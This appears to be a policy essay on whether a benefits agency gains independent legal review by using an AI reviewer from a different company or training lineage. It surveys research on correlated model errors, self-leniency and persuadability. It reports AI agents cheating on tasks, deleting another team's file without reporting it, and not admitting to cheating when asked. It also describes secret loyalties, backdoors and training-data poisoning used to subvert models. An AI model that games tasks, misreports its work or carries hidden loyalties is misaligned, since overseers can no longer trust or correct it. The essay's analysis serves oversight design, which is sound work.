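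Models still fail on some questions that have clear answers. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested whether they could apply eligibility and insurance rules, and found that they failed when one exception was nested inside another. In a set of 20 difficult cases, Claude Opus 4.7 got two wrong, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got one wrong each. In the study's baseline tests, every mistake denied people something the rules gave them. This is the dangerous kind of mistake for the benefits agency, because a reviewer that wrongly finds a tenant ineligible for a payment will approve an order to stop it.

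A workable definition of legal error has to distinguish plain questions from contested ones. A reviewer makes a legal error if it passes an order that no competent lawyer could defend, or blocks one that no competent lawyer would challenge. Where competent lawyers disagree, neither view of the law is an error, but the reviewer errs if it passes or blocks the order as though the law were settled instead of escalating it to a human. Plain cases can test a reviewer for clear mistakes, and a panel of lawyers can identify the questions that ought to go to a human. A later court ruling settles the question for future orders, but it does not prove that the reviewer should have known the answer.

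### Five hundred split appeals

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of models on contested law. It uses 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge dissented. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names to make the case harder for other models to recognise. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 then chose which party should win. Each model answered each question 20 times, with identical text and with settings meant to make its answers as repeatable as possible.

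Claude 3.5 still named different winners in different runs on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently from one run to the next. In one free-speech case, the result depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and all three models gave both answers in different runs.

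The models mostly gave unstable answers to different questions. All three were unstable on only 24 questions, though about 12 would be expected by chance, and the correlations between their stability scores were below 0.2. This somewhat supports using a different model as the reviewer, since it will often give a stable answer where the serving AI does not.

A firm answer was not much more likely to match the court's, however. GPT-4o agreed with the court 53.9% of the time, Claude 3.5 52.9% and Gemini 1.5 46.4%. The models agreed with one another far more often, between 70% and 79% of the time. From these rates one can work out how often two models were right when they agreed, taking the court's ruling as the answer:

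| Pair of models | How often they agreed | How often they matched the court when they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 72% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 | 70% | 50% |

Learning that Claude 3.5 agreed with GPT-4o would therefore have given an official almost no additional reason to expect the court to reach the same answer. The error correlations within these pairs, calculated with the formula for false agreement, are 0.41 to 0.58, similar to those between leading models on non-legal tasks.

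Blair-Stanek and Van Durme offer two explanations for the models' agreement. Similar legal texts and training methods may lead the models to similar answers, or the summaries may favour one side in a way that the full court record did not. If the summaries caused the agreement, the correlations overstate how alike the models are. A real reviewer could have the same problem, though, because it would depend on the serving AI's account of the facts. The low accuracy is also weaker evidence about the models' ability than it seems, since every case in the set had divided three experienced judges.

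Newer models have long since replaced all three. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) is the closest newer repeat. It tested 20 judge set-ups, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 split decisions, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The American cases came from the earlier dataset. When the models saw only the facts and the legal question, they gave their usual answer in 71% to 97% of runs, and the large commercial models did so in at least 89%. These newer models are more consistent, but they do not seem to predict court decisions any better. In the main experiment, where the models also read arguments from both sides, the large commercial models clearly preferred one party in 11 to 13 of the 15 cases. The preferred party had won in court in only 36% to 55% of those cases, though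 15 cases are too few to rule out an improvement.

Arguments changed the verdicts more than repetition did. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two sides, the winner changed in 11% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 58% for a small version of GPT-5.

Another test in the same study is closer to the agency's situation, in which the reviewer reads only the serving AI's case for the order. Each model first decided without reading any arguments, then decided again after reading an argument only for the side it had rejected. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 changed their verdicts in 7% to 19% of trials, depending on the model and how much reasoning it could do. DeepSeek's reasoning model did so in 74%, and the open-weight Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode did so in 93%. If the agency chose its reviewer only for being different, it could end up with one that the serving AI could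 easily persuade.

### Changing the wording or the method

Models also disagree about what a rule means. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had five open-weight models judge whether real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's principles for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one did so in more than 85%. That rule is much vaguer than a fourteen-day deadline, but statutes also contain words like "reasonable" and "necessary", which probably cause similar disagreement.

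He and colleagues then told the models how to interpret the five most disputed rules, using 12 methods based on those courts apply to statutes. One was to read the text narrowly, and another was to read it broadly in light of its purpose. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no method to follow. Most methods reduced disagreement for some rules, but only a few reduced it for the rule about humanity's benefit.

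The agency should therefore tell its reviewer to use the method the country's courts use. But giving both models the same method can make them agree more without making either right. The instruction also gives power to whoever writes it. If the minister's staff chose a broad reading of "notice", both models might accept the unopened online message as notice, and an official would see only that they agreed.

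The wording of a question can change a model's answer. American judges often ask how ordinary speakers would understand a legal text, and at least one has put such questions to chatbots. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes, asking about each in nine ways. One version asked whether the policyholder was covered, another whether he was *not* covered, and another whether the model disagreed that he was covered. Across 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, the verdict stayed the same under all nine wordings in only nine. When the four most troublesome wordings were left out, 33% of verdicts were consistent.

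Most of these models were small and had little training beyond the base model, so the figures are a poor guide to how a current reviewer would perform. The study does show that models can agree without assessing the dispute. Two versions of a small Llama model answered "covered" in all 138 disputes when the question took its simplest form, and a version of a larger one answered "not covered" in all 138. Neither the agreement between the small models nor their disagreement with the larger one depended on the facts of the disputes. Before the agency draws conclusions from agreement or dissent, it should check that each model's verdict changes when the facts change.

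### Where human examiners split

Models can also agree on a question that has divided human experts. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three qualified examiners and 26 models grade the same 15 answers to a mock Thai bar exam. Each grader had the question, the official grading rules and a model answer.

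Three of the exam answers reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the code that decided the point. The grading rules do not cover this case. One examiner regarded the reasoning as unusable and gave the answers 1, 1 and 2 out of 10, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. Of the 26 models, 22 graded in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and three graded between the lenient and strict ranges. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, came close to the strict examiner, though its grades did not consistently fall in the strict range.

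The three leading models that the researchers studied most closely all identified the missing section in their explanations. They disagreed with the strict examiner only about how much it mattered.

On Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, the three leading models scored 0.77 across all 15 answers and the examiners scored 0.36. On the ten answers to the other two questions, both groups scored 0.75, so the models' greater agreement came from the question on which the examiners disagreed. Only three exam answers produced the split, which is too few to estimate how often models miss a minority view. But the 26 models came from many American and Chinese developers, and choosing among them by developer, size or price would not have found one that shared the strict examiner's reading. If a benefits rule were contested in the same way, a court might later adopt the strict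 view.

In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a model settles on a single meaning for a term that has several legitimate ones. They warn that different models may all settle on the same meaning. Their argument is conceptual, and the Thai exam is a small example of what they describe.

*Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) reports an even higher figure, but for a different kind of agreement. Twenty-three models answered 74 questions from Brazilian exams for new judges, and four leading models graded the answers. The graders ranked the 23 models almost identically, with a Kendall's W of 0.984, where 1 means identical rankings.

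Agreement on a ranking does not imply agreement on single verdicts. Each model's place depends on its average over 74 questions, so two graders can disagree about many individual answers and still produce the same ranking. They can also agree on the ranking but differ in strictness. GPT-5.1 gave Claude Opus 4.5 an average of 5.89 out of 10, while Gemini 3 Pro gave it 6.97, although both placed it near the top. With a pass mark of 6, GPT-5.1 would have failed it and Gemini 3 Pro would have passed it. A legal reviewer has to decide whether a particular order is lawful, so a high W is no evidence that another reviewer would reach the same verdict. The graders also had an official marking scheme for every question, which no reviewer of a new government order would have. Pires and colleagues warn that agreement between graders does not mean they are correct.

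### What an official can infer

If the serving AI and the reviewer both pass an order that raises only plain questions of law, the official has good reason to think it breaks no obvious rule, provided that the facts in the file are true and no nested exception applies. If the order raises a contested question, their agreement is very weak evidence of what a court would decide. A pass alone does not show the official whether the law was clear. The agency could ask the reviewer to write the best argument against every order it passes, and send the order to a lawyer if that argument is serious. A good reviewer should be able to write a strong argument against the notice that went to unopened accounts.

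A dissent shows that at least one model found a reason to stop the order, but the order may still be lawful and the dissent may be due to chance. If a model would block an order in 70% of runs and pass it in 30%, two copies of it would disagree 42% of the time. The agency should therefore measure how often a reviewer gives different answers on the same file before it attributes a dissent by another company's model to real independence. If a dissent persists when the reviewer is given the same file again, a lawyer should review it, since it points to either a mistake by one of the models or an unsettled question of law.

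Running the reviewer again is safe only if the agency keeps every verdict. Otherwise, an official could resubmit that order until it passed, with an 83% chance of success within five attempts. Sending an order to a lawyer after any block would prevent this, but it would delay more lawful orders. If the reviewer blocks a lawful order by chance in 3% of runs, five runs would send about 14% of lawful orders to a lawyer.

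## A reviewer from a different company

On the evidence so far, the benefits agency would gain little accuracy by buying its legal reviewer from a second company. The better reasons for doing so concern who has power over the reviewer.

### What a second company controls

If one company supplies both the serving AI and the reviewer, it can retrain both at any time, and a single update could change how both treat the fourteen-day rule. The agency could insist on a fixed version or run an open-weight model on its own machines, but it would then also miss the company's corrections.

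The company also writes the specifications for both the serving AI and the reviewer. If it tells its models to defer to a government department's reading of the department's own statute, both will defer. A second company might write the same rule, but it would have to decide to do so separately.

One supplier is also easier to pressure than two. Forethought sketches a scenario in which a popular president demands that AI systems throughout the executive branch put presidential directives first and make only minimal legal checks. If one company supplied both models at the benefits agency, a minister who wanted something similar could get both changed by threatening one contract. With two suppliers, the minister would have to threaten both, and either could refuse or go to a newspaper. Having two suppliers helps little against a law or a public instruction that binds every supplier.

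The company that sells the serving AI also earns more as the agency uses it more, and every block delays work and makes the product look unreliable. If the same company sells the reviewer, its staff may make the reviewer more lenient without being ordered to, because they will hear many complaints about blocked orders and very few about unlawful orders that got through. A second company doesn't have the same incentive, since it loses nothing when the serving AI looks bad.

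### One hidden loyalty in two models

The clearest advantage of using a reviewer from a second company is protection against secret loyalties. Suppose the minister has an ally high up at the serving AI's developer who trains the model to favour the minister's party when it can do so unnoticed.

The ally could do the same to any reviewer that the company makes. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) counts company leaders among the most worrying attackers, because they have direct access to training systems and can bypass security. The ally might not need to target the reviewer separately. Forethought describes a chief executive who directs the company's AI workforce to make the next generation of models loyal, and each generation then does the same to the next. In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, this continues until all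 of the company's superintelligent systems share the loyalty. That would require AI able to do nearly all AI research, but a reviewer built this way would inherit the loyalty of the systems that built it.

The agency would probably not find the loyalty by testing the reviewer before buying it. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026) describes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger trained open-weight Qwen 2.5 models to favour a particular actor under narrow conditions. Auditors with realistic access who could see only the models' behaviour could not tell them from ordinary models. Asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its broad structure.

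A second company's model probably has no loyalty to this minister, because it would have one only if somebody had managed to install it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* therefore treats secret loyalties as uncorrelated across companies, and suggests that a government with doubts about one company's model have Claude, Gemini and GPT check each other's work. But two companies' models can make the same honest legal mistake without any contact between the companies. The same essay warns that misalignment, in which a model acquires goals nobody intended, may also appear at every company at once if the underlying problem is hard enough.

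To get the unlawful order past a second company's reviewer, the minister would need another ally there. That ally would have to get access to a different training process and make the loyalty survive later training. The second attempt would also raise the risk of getting caught, and an investigator who traced the plot at one company could warn the other.

Some invented figures show how much a second developer could reduce the risk. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the minister's allies have subverted any given developer, and that subverting a developer corrupts all its models. With one developer, the chance that both the serving AI and the reviewer are loyal to the minister is 2%. With two developers and unrelated attacks, it is 0.04%. If success at the first company raises the chance of success at the second to 25%, it is 0.5%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.23 between the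 two subversions. The second company then cuts the risk by a factor of four, compared with a factor of fifty if the attacks were unrelated.

A model can also favour someone without anyone having planned it. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI called this unintended and traced it to the model's knowledge of where it came from. A second xAI model might well have done the same, but another company's model would not have had that reason to consult Musk's views.

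The second company's review has two limits, even if the company is perfectly honest. First, the serving AI could choose whom to investigate by how their district voted, then give every one of them fourteen days' notice. Each order would look lawful on its own, so a reviewer that saw one file at a time would pass them all. Second, because the reviewer has a veto, an attacker who only wants to obstruct the agency can subvert the reviewer alone.

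### When one attacker reaches both companies

All this assumes that subverting one company gives an attacker little help with the other. Shared training material is the most obvious exception. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text later let users get around the model's safety guardrails. Pliny did not need an insider at DeepSeek, and any other developer that collected the same code would also have collected the malicious text.

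Banerjee and Aarne also cite Anthropic researchers who needed only 250 malicious documents to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. It is much cruder than a loyalty that a model can act on without a fixed trigger, but it could still be enough for the benefits order if a certain phrase in the minister's instruction made both models ignore the notice period.

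The companies may also share tools and suppliers. Both might buy training examples from the same contractor or write their training software with the same AI coding agent. A corrupt contractor might need to supply only a few poisoned examples. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 were enough to install a backdoor in a safety classifier, a model that screens for harmful content. The classifier lost so little robustness that testers could miss the backdoor. A loyalty might also pass from one company's model to the other's if the second model were trained on the first one's outputs.

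Finally, a state's intelligence service could have people in both companies. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that several states will have covert access to the leading companies by the time AI can automate AI research, but gives the difficulty of penetrating all of them at once as a reason for less concern. The benefits agency, however, uses only two companies, and an attacker could probably learn which two from the procurement notices. The agency could choose the reviewer for each order at random from several companies' models, so that an attacker who had subverted two companies could not count on the reviewer coming from one of them.

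According to the same essay, one company will more likely than not pull far ahead of the rest. A second company's reviewer might then be honest but too weak to notice what the serving AI had hidden. The essay still describes checks across companies as worthwhile. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* goes further and recommends that governments buy AI from several vendors and get their evaluation tools from sources independent of the systems those tools evaluate. This reasoning extends easily to legal reviewers, though they are not quite evaluation tools.

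### Leniency towards a model's own work

A same-company reviewer might also be lenient toward the serving AI even if no one has tampered with it. The best evidence on this is *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, mostly on code and on actions taken through software tools.

Each model rated the same piece of work in different settings, so any change in the rating came from the setting. In the baseline, the work appeared in a new conversation as something a user had submitted. In the other settings, the model rated the work straight after producing it, either in the same reply or in the next one.

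For code, the researchers ran tests to find out which patches worked, then measured how well the ratings separated good patches from bad. Their measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen good patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one. It was 0.99 in the baseline. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in the conversation where it had written them, AUROC fell to 0.89 if the rating came in the same reply as the patch and 0.92 if it came in the next. The drop came mostly from higher ratings for bad patches.

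The effect was larger in other tests. In one, the models had obeyed malicious instructions hidden in a program's comments and written insecure code. Monitors were five times as likely to approve the code when it appeared as their own earlier work. In another, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Letting a model reason more did not reliably reduce the effect.

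A different model removes most of this bias, even if the same company made it. Khullar and colleagues compared many pairs of models and found that models inflated ratings mainly when rating their own output. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 on GPT-5's patches even when the conversation made them look like its own. But GPT-5 also scored 0.99 on its own patches in a new conversation. The agency could therefore avoid this bias nearly as well by sending each order to the reviewer in a new conversation, even if the reviewer were a second copy of the serving AI. The tests were short and did not involve law, so the size of the effect in a long benefits case is uncertain.

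Telling the model who had written the code made little difference. Its average ratings out of ten usually stayed within half a point whether the instructions attributed the code to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. The agency therefore could not remove the bias by adding a sentence to the reviewer's instructions if the review still took place in the serving AI's own conversation.

A fresh file would not remove a second kind of leniency. Goel and colleagues had nine open-weight models mark the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 exam questions, with no answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that tended to make the same mistakes as the judges themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Some of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble each other and deserve high marks. After the researchers corrected for accuracy, the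 correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Similarity accounted for roughly 12% to 42% of the variation in marks that accuracy could not explain.

One large Qwen model, for instance, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a large Llama model's. The Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, answering 51% correctly compared with the small Qwen model's 41%.

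This result may be largely the shared error described in earlier sections rather than favouritism, because a judge with no answer key will accept a wrong answer if it would make the same mistake. The leniency also extended beyond model families to any pair of models with similar mistakes. Using a sibling model or a rival company's model as the judge would therefore remove little of it unless that model made different mistakes.

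### Companies whose agents cheat more, and less

Companies also differ in how their models behave under pressure to finish a task. The security company Gray Swan publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026). The tracker's reward-hacking test measures how often each of 20 models cheats to complete ordinary tasks when working as an agent.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios, in which cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. One agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. An AI reviewer with the same habits might record that it had checked the current statute when it had not.

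| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, so the developer matters. But Google's best and worst models here are about 55 percentage points apart, which is nearly the range of the whole table. Gray Swan's reports on Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen are dated only six days apart, yet the two models' rates differ by more than ten points. An agency that knows only that a model comes from Google can therefore predict very little about this risk.

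Suppose the serving AI is GPT-6.2 Astra. A rule requiring a reviewer from a different company would exclude GPT-6.2 Sol, which cheated in 1.1% of runs, and allow Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in 62.8%. The agency would protect itself against a disloyal OpenAI employee by accepting a reviewer that often cheats. The choice of company and model may well matter more than whether the company is a different one. A sensible rule would first set a minimum standard of conduct, then apply the requirement for a second developer only among the models that meet it.

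The exact ranking is less reliable than the spread. Faisal notes wide margins of error, from 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, and reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to developers. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2 on another benchmark, although the two scored about the same in Gray Swan's tests. In a separate, tentative experiment, peralice added one line telling Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark, and its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, so a low score may partly reflect how well a model recognises a test.

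The agency also cannot rely on asking the model. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026).

Companies also rank differently depending on the hazard. Google's newest models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Resistance to this attack is important for a legal reviewer because its main work is reading documents written by the serving AI.

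### A rival with its own motives

The obvious objection to using a second company is that it competes with the first. If the reviewer keeps blocking the serving AI's orders, the agency may conclude that the serving AI performs poorly and buy the rival's instead. The reviewer's developer would also see much of its competitor's work.

The rival could also have reasons to be lenient. It might review the first company's system at the benefits agency while the first company reviews its system at the tax office, and then neither would gain from being strict. The companies may share an investor or a cloud supplier. The rival also wants to keep its own contract with an agency whose managers probably dislike the delays a strict review can cause.

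The contract can fix some of this. The agency can pay a flat fee for each review, whatever the verdict, and bar the reviewer's developer for a few years from bidding to replace the serving AI. It can also remove the serving AI's name from the file and forbid the reviewer's developer to use what the reviewer reads. Removing the name has a limited effect, since the developer's staff will usually know whose system the agency has bought, and the style of the drafts may reveal it.

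A company would also find it harder to act on its motives through a model than through a human inspector. The model will not become biased against a competitor just because the sales department is. Somebody would have to train the bias into it secretly, and employees could expose that. Khullar and colleagues found that ratings hardly changed with the stated author, which is mildly reassuring, although they did not name a commercial rival as the author.

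The agency can check whether the reviewer is too strict by counting how many of its blocks a human lawyer overturns. It could check whether the reviewer is too lenient by planting unlawful test orders, half under the rival's name and half under another developer's. If the reviewer passed 10 of 100 orders under one name and 25 of 100 under the other, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The test would miss a bias that affected only orders from one minister's office, unless some of the planted orders seemed to come from there.

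## A reviewer trained in a different way

Buying from a second company stops the first company from altering the reviewer, but the second company may have built its product on the first one's model. The agency therefore also needs to know how the two models' training differs. The table lists differences in training from smallest to largest.

| What differs | What this changes | What stays shared |
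|---|---|---|
| The prompt | How the model approaches the task and sets out its answer | All the weights, and so everything the model has learned |
| Legal training on the same base model | Knowledge of the legal texts in the new training set | Most general knowledge, gaps and habits of judgment |
| All later training on the same base model | What the model refuses, whom it defers to and how strict it is | The base model's knowledge and gaps |
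| The base model | The weights from the first day of training | Much of the public text that both developers collected |
| The base model and its training data | Which texts, and which mistakes in them, the model could learn from | The statutes and judgments themselves |

### New instructions for the same model

The easiest way to get a "different" reviewer is to give a second copy of the serving AI a new prompt (the instructions a model receives with its task). *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) measured how much new prompts add. It tested seven models from seven developers, each with three substantially different prompts, for a total of 21 judge configurations. Each configuration read 12,726 product listings in four languages and decided whether the text supported a claim such as "colour: silver", contradicted it or left it open.

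Errors correlated at 0.53 when the same model judged under two prompts, and at 0.34 when two different models judged. (The study calls the first figure "within-family", but each family contained only one model.) If the same correlations held for legal review and each model missed 10% of unlawful orders, a copy of the serving AI with a new prompt would pass 58 of every 100 unlawful orders the serving AI had missed, and a different model would pass 41.

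The mean correlation across all pairs was 0.36, so the 21 configurations gave about 2.6 effective votes. Seven models with one prompt each would have given about 2.3. A single configuration was right 88.0% of the time on average. Using three prompts with one model raised this to 89.9%, while using three models with one prompt each raised it to 91.8% with the same number of calls.

The true correlations may be higher. The researchers accepted 89% of the reference labels without a human check because the panel's majority agreed with them. If a label was wrong and most judges made the same mistake, their answer was therefore counted as correct. An expert who audited 400 of those labels overturned 12.

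### A legal specialist on the serving AI's base model

A specialist legal model seems the natural choice of reviewer. Developers usually make one by fine-tuning an existing model, or training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Harvey, a legal software company, made its Tenet model this way from Kimi K3, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot. Until then, Harvey had sent its customers' work to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*.

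If the benefits agency's serving AI also ran on Kimi K3, Tenet would come from a different developer and have legal training that the serving AI lacked. But both models would have started with everything Kimi K3 had learned, including any errors.

Two experiments suggest that much of this survives later training. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and trained copies of each on its own instruction examples and on the other's. They scored the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases, such as judging a treatment differently when its success rate is restated as a death rate. The models grouped more closely by base model than by instruction examples. On a measure where 0 means no grouping and 1 means perfectly separate groups, grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction examples scored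 0.028. Both groupings are loose, and the models are small and old, but Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained.

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, examined how a base model's knowledge shapes what it learns next. They assigned an animal to each continent, such as a crab to Europe and a zebra to Asia, and trained models to link places to animals without revealing the rule. A model that had learned "Paris, crab" then had to choose an animal for Munich. They repeated this with 70 kinds of fact and eleven models, retraining all the weights each time.

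Success depended heavily on how easily a simple classifier could read the original fact, here the continent, from the base model's internal activity, with a correlation between 0.87 and 0.92 within each model. A model that answered "zebra" for Munich had in effect placed Munich in Asia, and the continents implied by such wrong answers tended to be ones the classifier also ranked highly. The retrained model was applying what it had newly learned to a confusion already present in the base model.

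Something similar could happen with benefits law. Suppose the base model has wrongly grouped housing payments with discretionary grants, which an agency can stop without notice. Even if two models built on it learned the notice rules perfectly from different textbooks, both would still apply the wrong rule to housing payments.

Legal training has value. If the specialist's new training examples include the current statute, it may catch the repealed rule that the serving AI relied on. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that its best specially trained model scored 0.689 on legal knowledge, compared with 0.644 for Gemini 3 Pro. But the starting model matters a great deal. On the same benchmark, two older legal specialists averaged only 0.37 and 0.45 overall, while Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.75. An agency may reasonably buy a specialist for its accuracy, but it should not count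 the specialist as an independent check if the specialist and the serving AI share a base model.

### When the specification differs

Developers can also change much more than legal knowledge in later training. One developer may train a base model to defer to a department's reading of a statute, and another may train the same base model to resolve doubts in favour of the citizen. The two models would often disagree about the agency's orders, but that would not make them independent in the way the agency needs.

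Suppose a developer's specification biases its model against benefit cuts, so that the model blocks 30% of all orders to stop payments, whether or not they are lawful. Its errors would have zero correlation with the serving AI's. It would catch 30% of the unlawful orders that the serving AI missed, but it would also block 30% of lawful orders, which is no better than blocking 30% of orders at random. Low error correlation is therefore useful only in a reviewer that can tell lawful orders from unlawful ones.

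There is a little evidence that later training can give two models different values even when they share a base. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) compared models' preferences over 15 outcomes. The preferences of Llama 3.1-70B and Hermes 3.1, which share base weights, had a correlation of only 0.05, while Llama's correlation with a DeepSeek model was 0.60. However, Hermes gave a usable answer in only 37% of calls, and its correlation with every other model was 0.26 or lower, so much of the apparent difference could be noise.

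This result is compatible with Itzhak and colleagues' finding. Developers use later training to directly shape what a model prefers and refuses, but usually not to change how it misjudges percentages or classifies a housing payment. A new specification is therefore most likely to help when the fault is in the old one. If the serving AI's developer has trained it to accept whatever government lawyers say, a reviewer without that training could notice that the order skips the fourteen days.

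Reviewers with different values can also be useful on contested questions, such as whether a message to an unopened online account counts as notice. Their disagreement may show that the answer depends on how much weight a reader gives to fairness, and neither company has the authority to settle that in a specification.

The agency could separate the two kinds of disagreement by giving both models the same written legal standard, including the method of interpretation that the country's courts use, and having them review the same orders again. Disagreements that disappeared probably came from the specifications. Those that remained would more likely come from differences in knowledge or reasoning, particularly if the dissenting model cited a relevant provision that the other left out.

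### A separate base model and separate data

Using a separate base model avoids inherited weights, but its developer may have trained it on much the same text. Spiro suggests three reasons why GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made such similar forecasting errors: overlapping training data, similar designs, and similar methods of making the models helpful.

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, show mathematically why shared data matters. Training a model again on the same data can remove errors that depend on chance events during training, such as random starting values, but it will not help much with errors that arise because the data lacked what the model needed.

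If a type of case makes up a share p of all cases, the chance that a random sample of n cases contains none of that type is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a type that occurs once in 10,000 cases, a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of missing it. If it does, every model trained on that sample could get such cases wrong, even if different companies trained them. If two companies each drew a separate sample of that size, the chance of both missing it would be about 14%.

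Real developers collect many of the same websites rather than drawing separate samples, so an obscure transitional rule missing from one collection is probably missing from the other. The calculation also leaves out errors in the text itself, which more web text would not correct. For example, thousands of pages still describe the repealed rule.

A developer could deliberately train a reviewer on different data, such as on an official, dated collection of statutes and on tribunal decisions that are not on the open web. This might help the agency more than using a reviewer from a second company that trained on the same web pages. But a model trained only on unusual sources will probably know less in general, so adding legal sources to ordinary training data seems wiser than replacing that data.

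### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Separate weights and websites may not be enough if one model learned from another's output. Evidence for this comes from subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, then train a "student" model on the rest and ask for its favourite animal. The student often says "cat", although the lists contained no text about animals.

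In the original experiments, the effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same model. Cloud and colleagues' theory offers an explanation. The instruction to love cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces. When a student with the same initial weights learns to produce those numbers, training pushes its weights toward the teacher's, so it also comes to like cats. A student with different initial weights can learn the numbers without picking up that preference.

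The agency worries that a secret loyalty could pass from the serving AI to its reviewer. If a company trained the reviewer on the serving AI's outputs, and both had the same base model, the loyalty might pass through contract summaries or computer code that no inspector would find suspicious.

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. They attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. The add-on's "rank" sets its size. In their tests, the trait transferred best at middling ranks, weakened at very low and very high ones, and disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the surrounding text. One student model named wolves in 50% of answers when the test used the same standing instructions as its training, but in only 13% when it had no instructions, compared with 9% for the untrained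 model.

Later experiments contradict the claim that LoRA is necessary. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate, the size of each training step, for every rank. When Feng and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each rank, the smallest add-ons passed on the trait most strongly. With 25,800 training examples, a student with the smallest add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully retrained student. With 500,000 examples, full retraining also passed on the trait strongly. Feng and colleagues suggest that the hidden preference is a simple change to the model, and that training tends to produce simple changes when there are many examples or the model has little freedom to memorise them.

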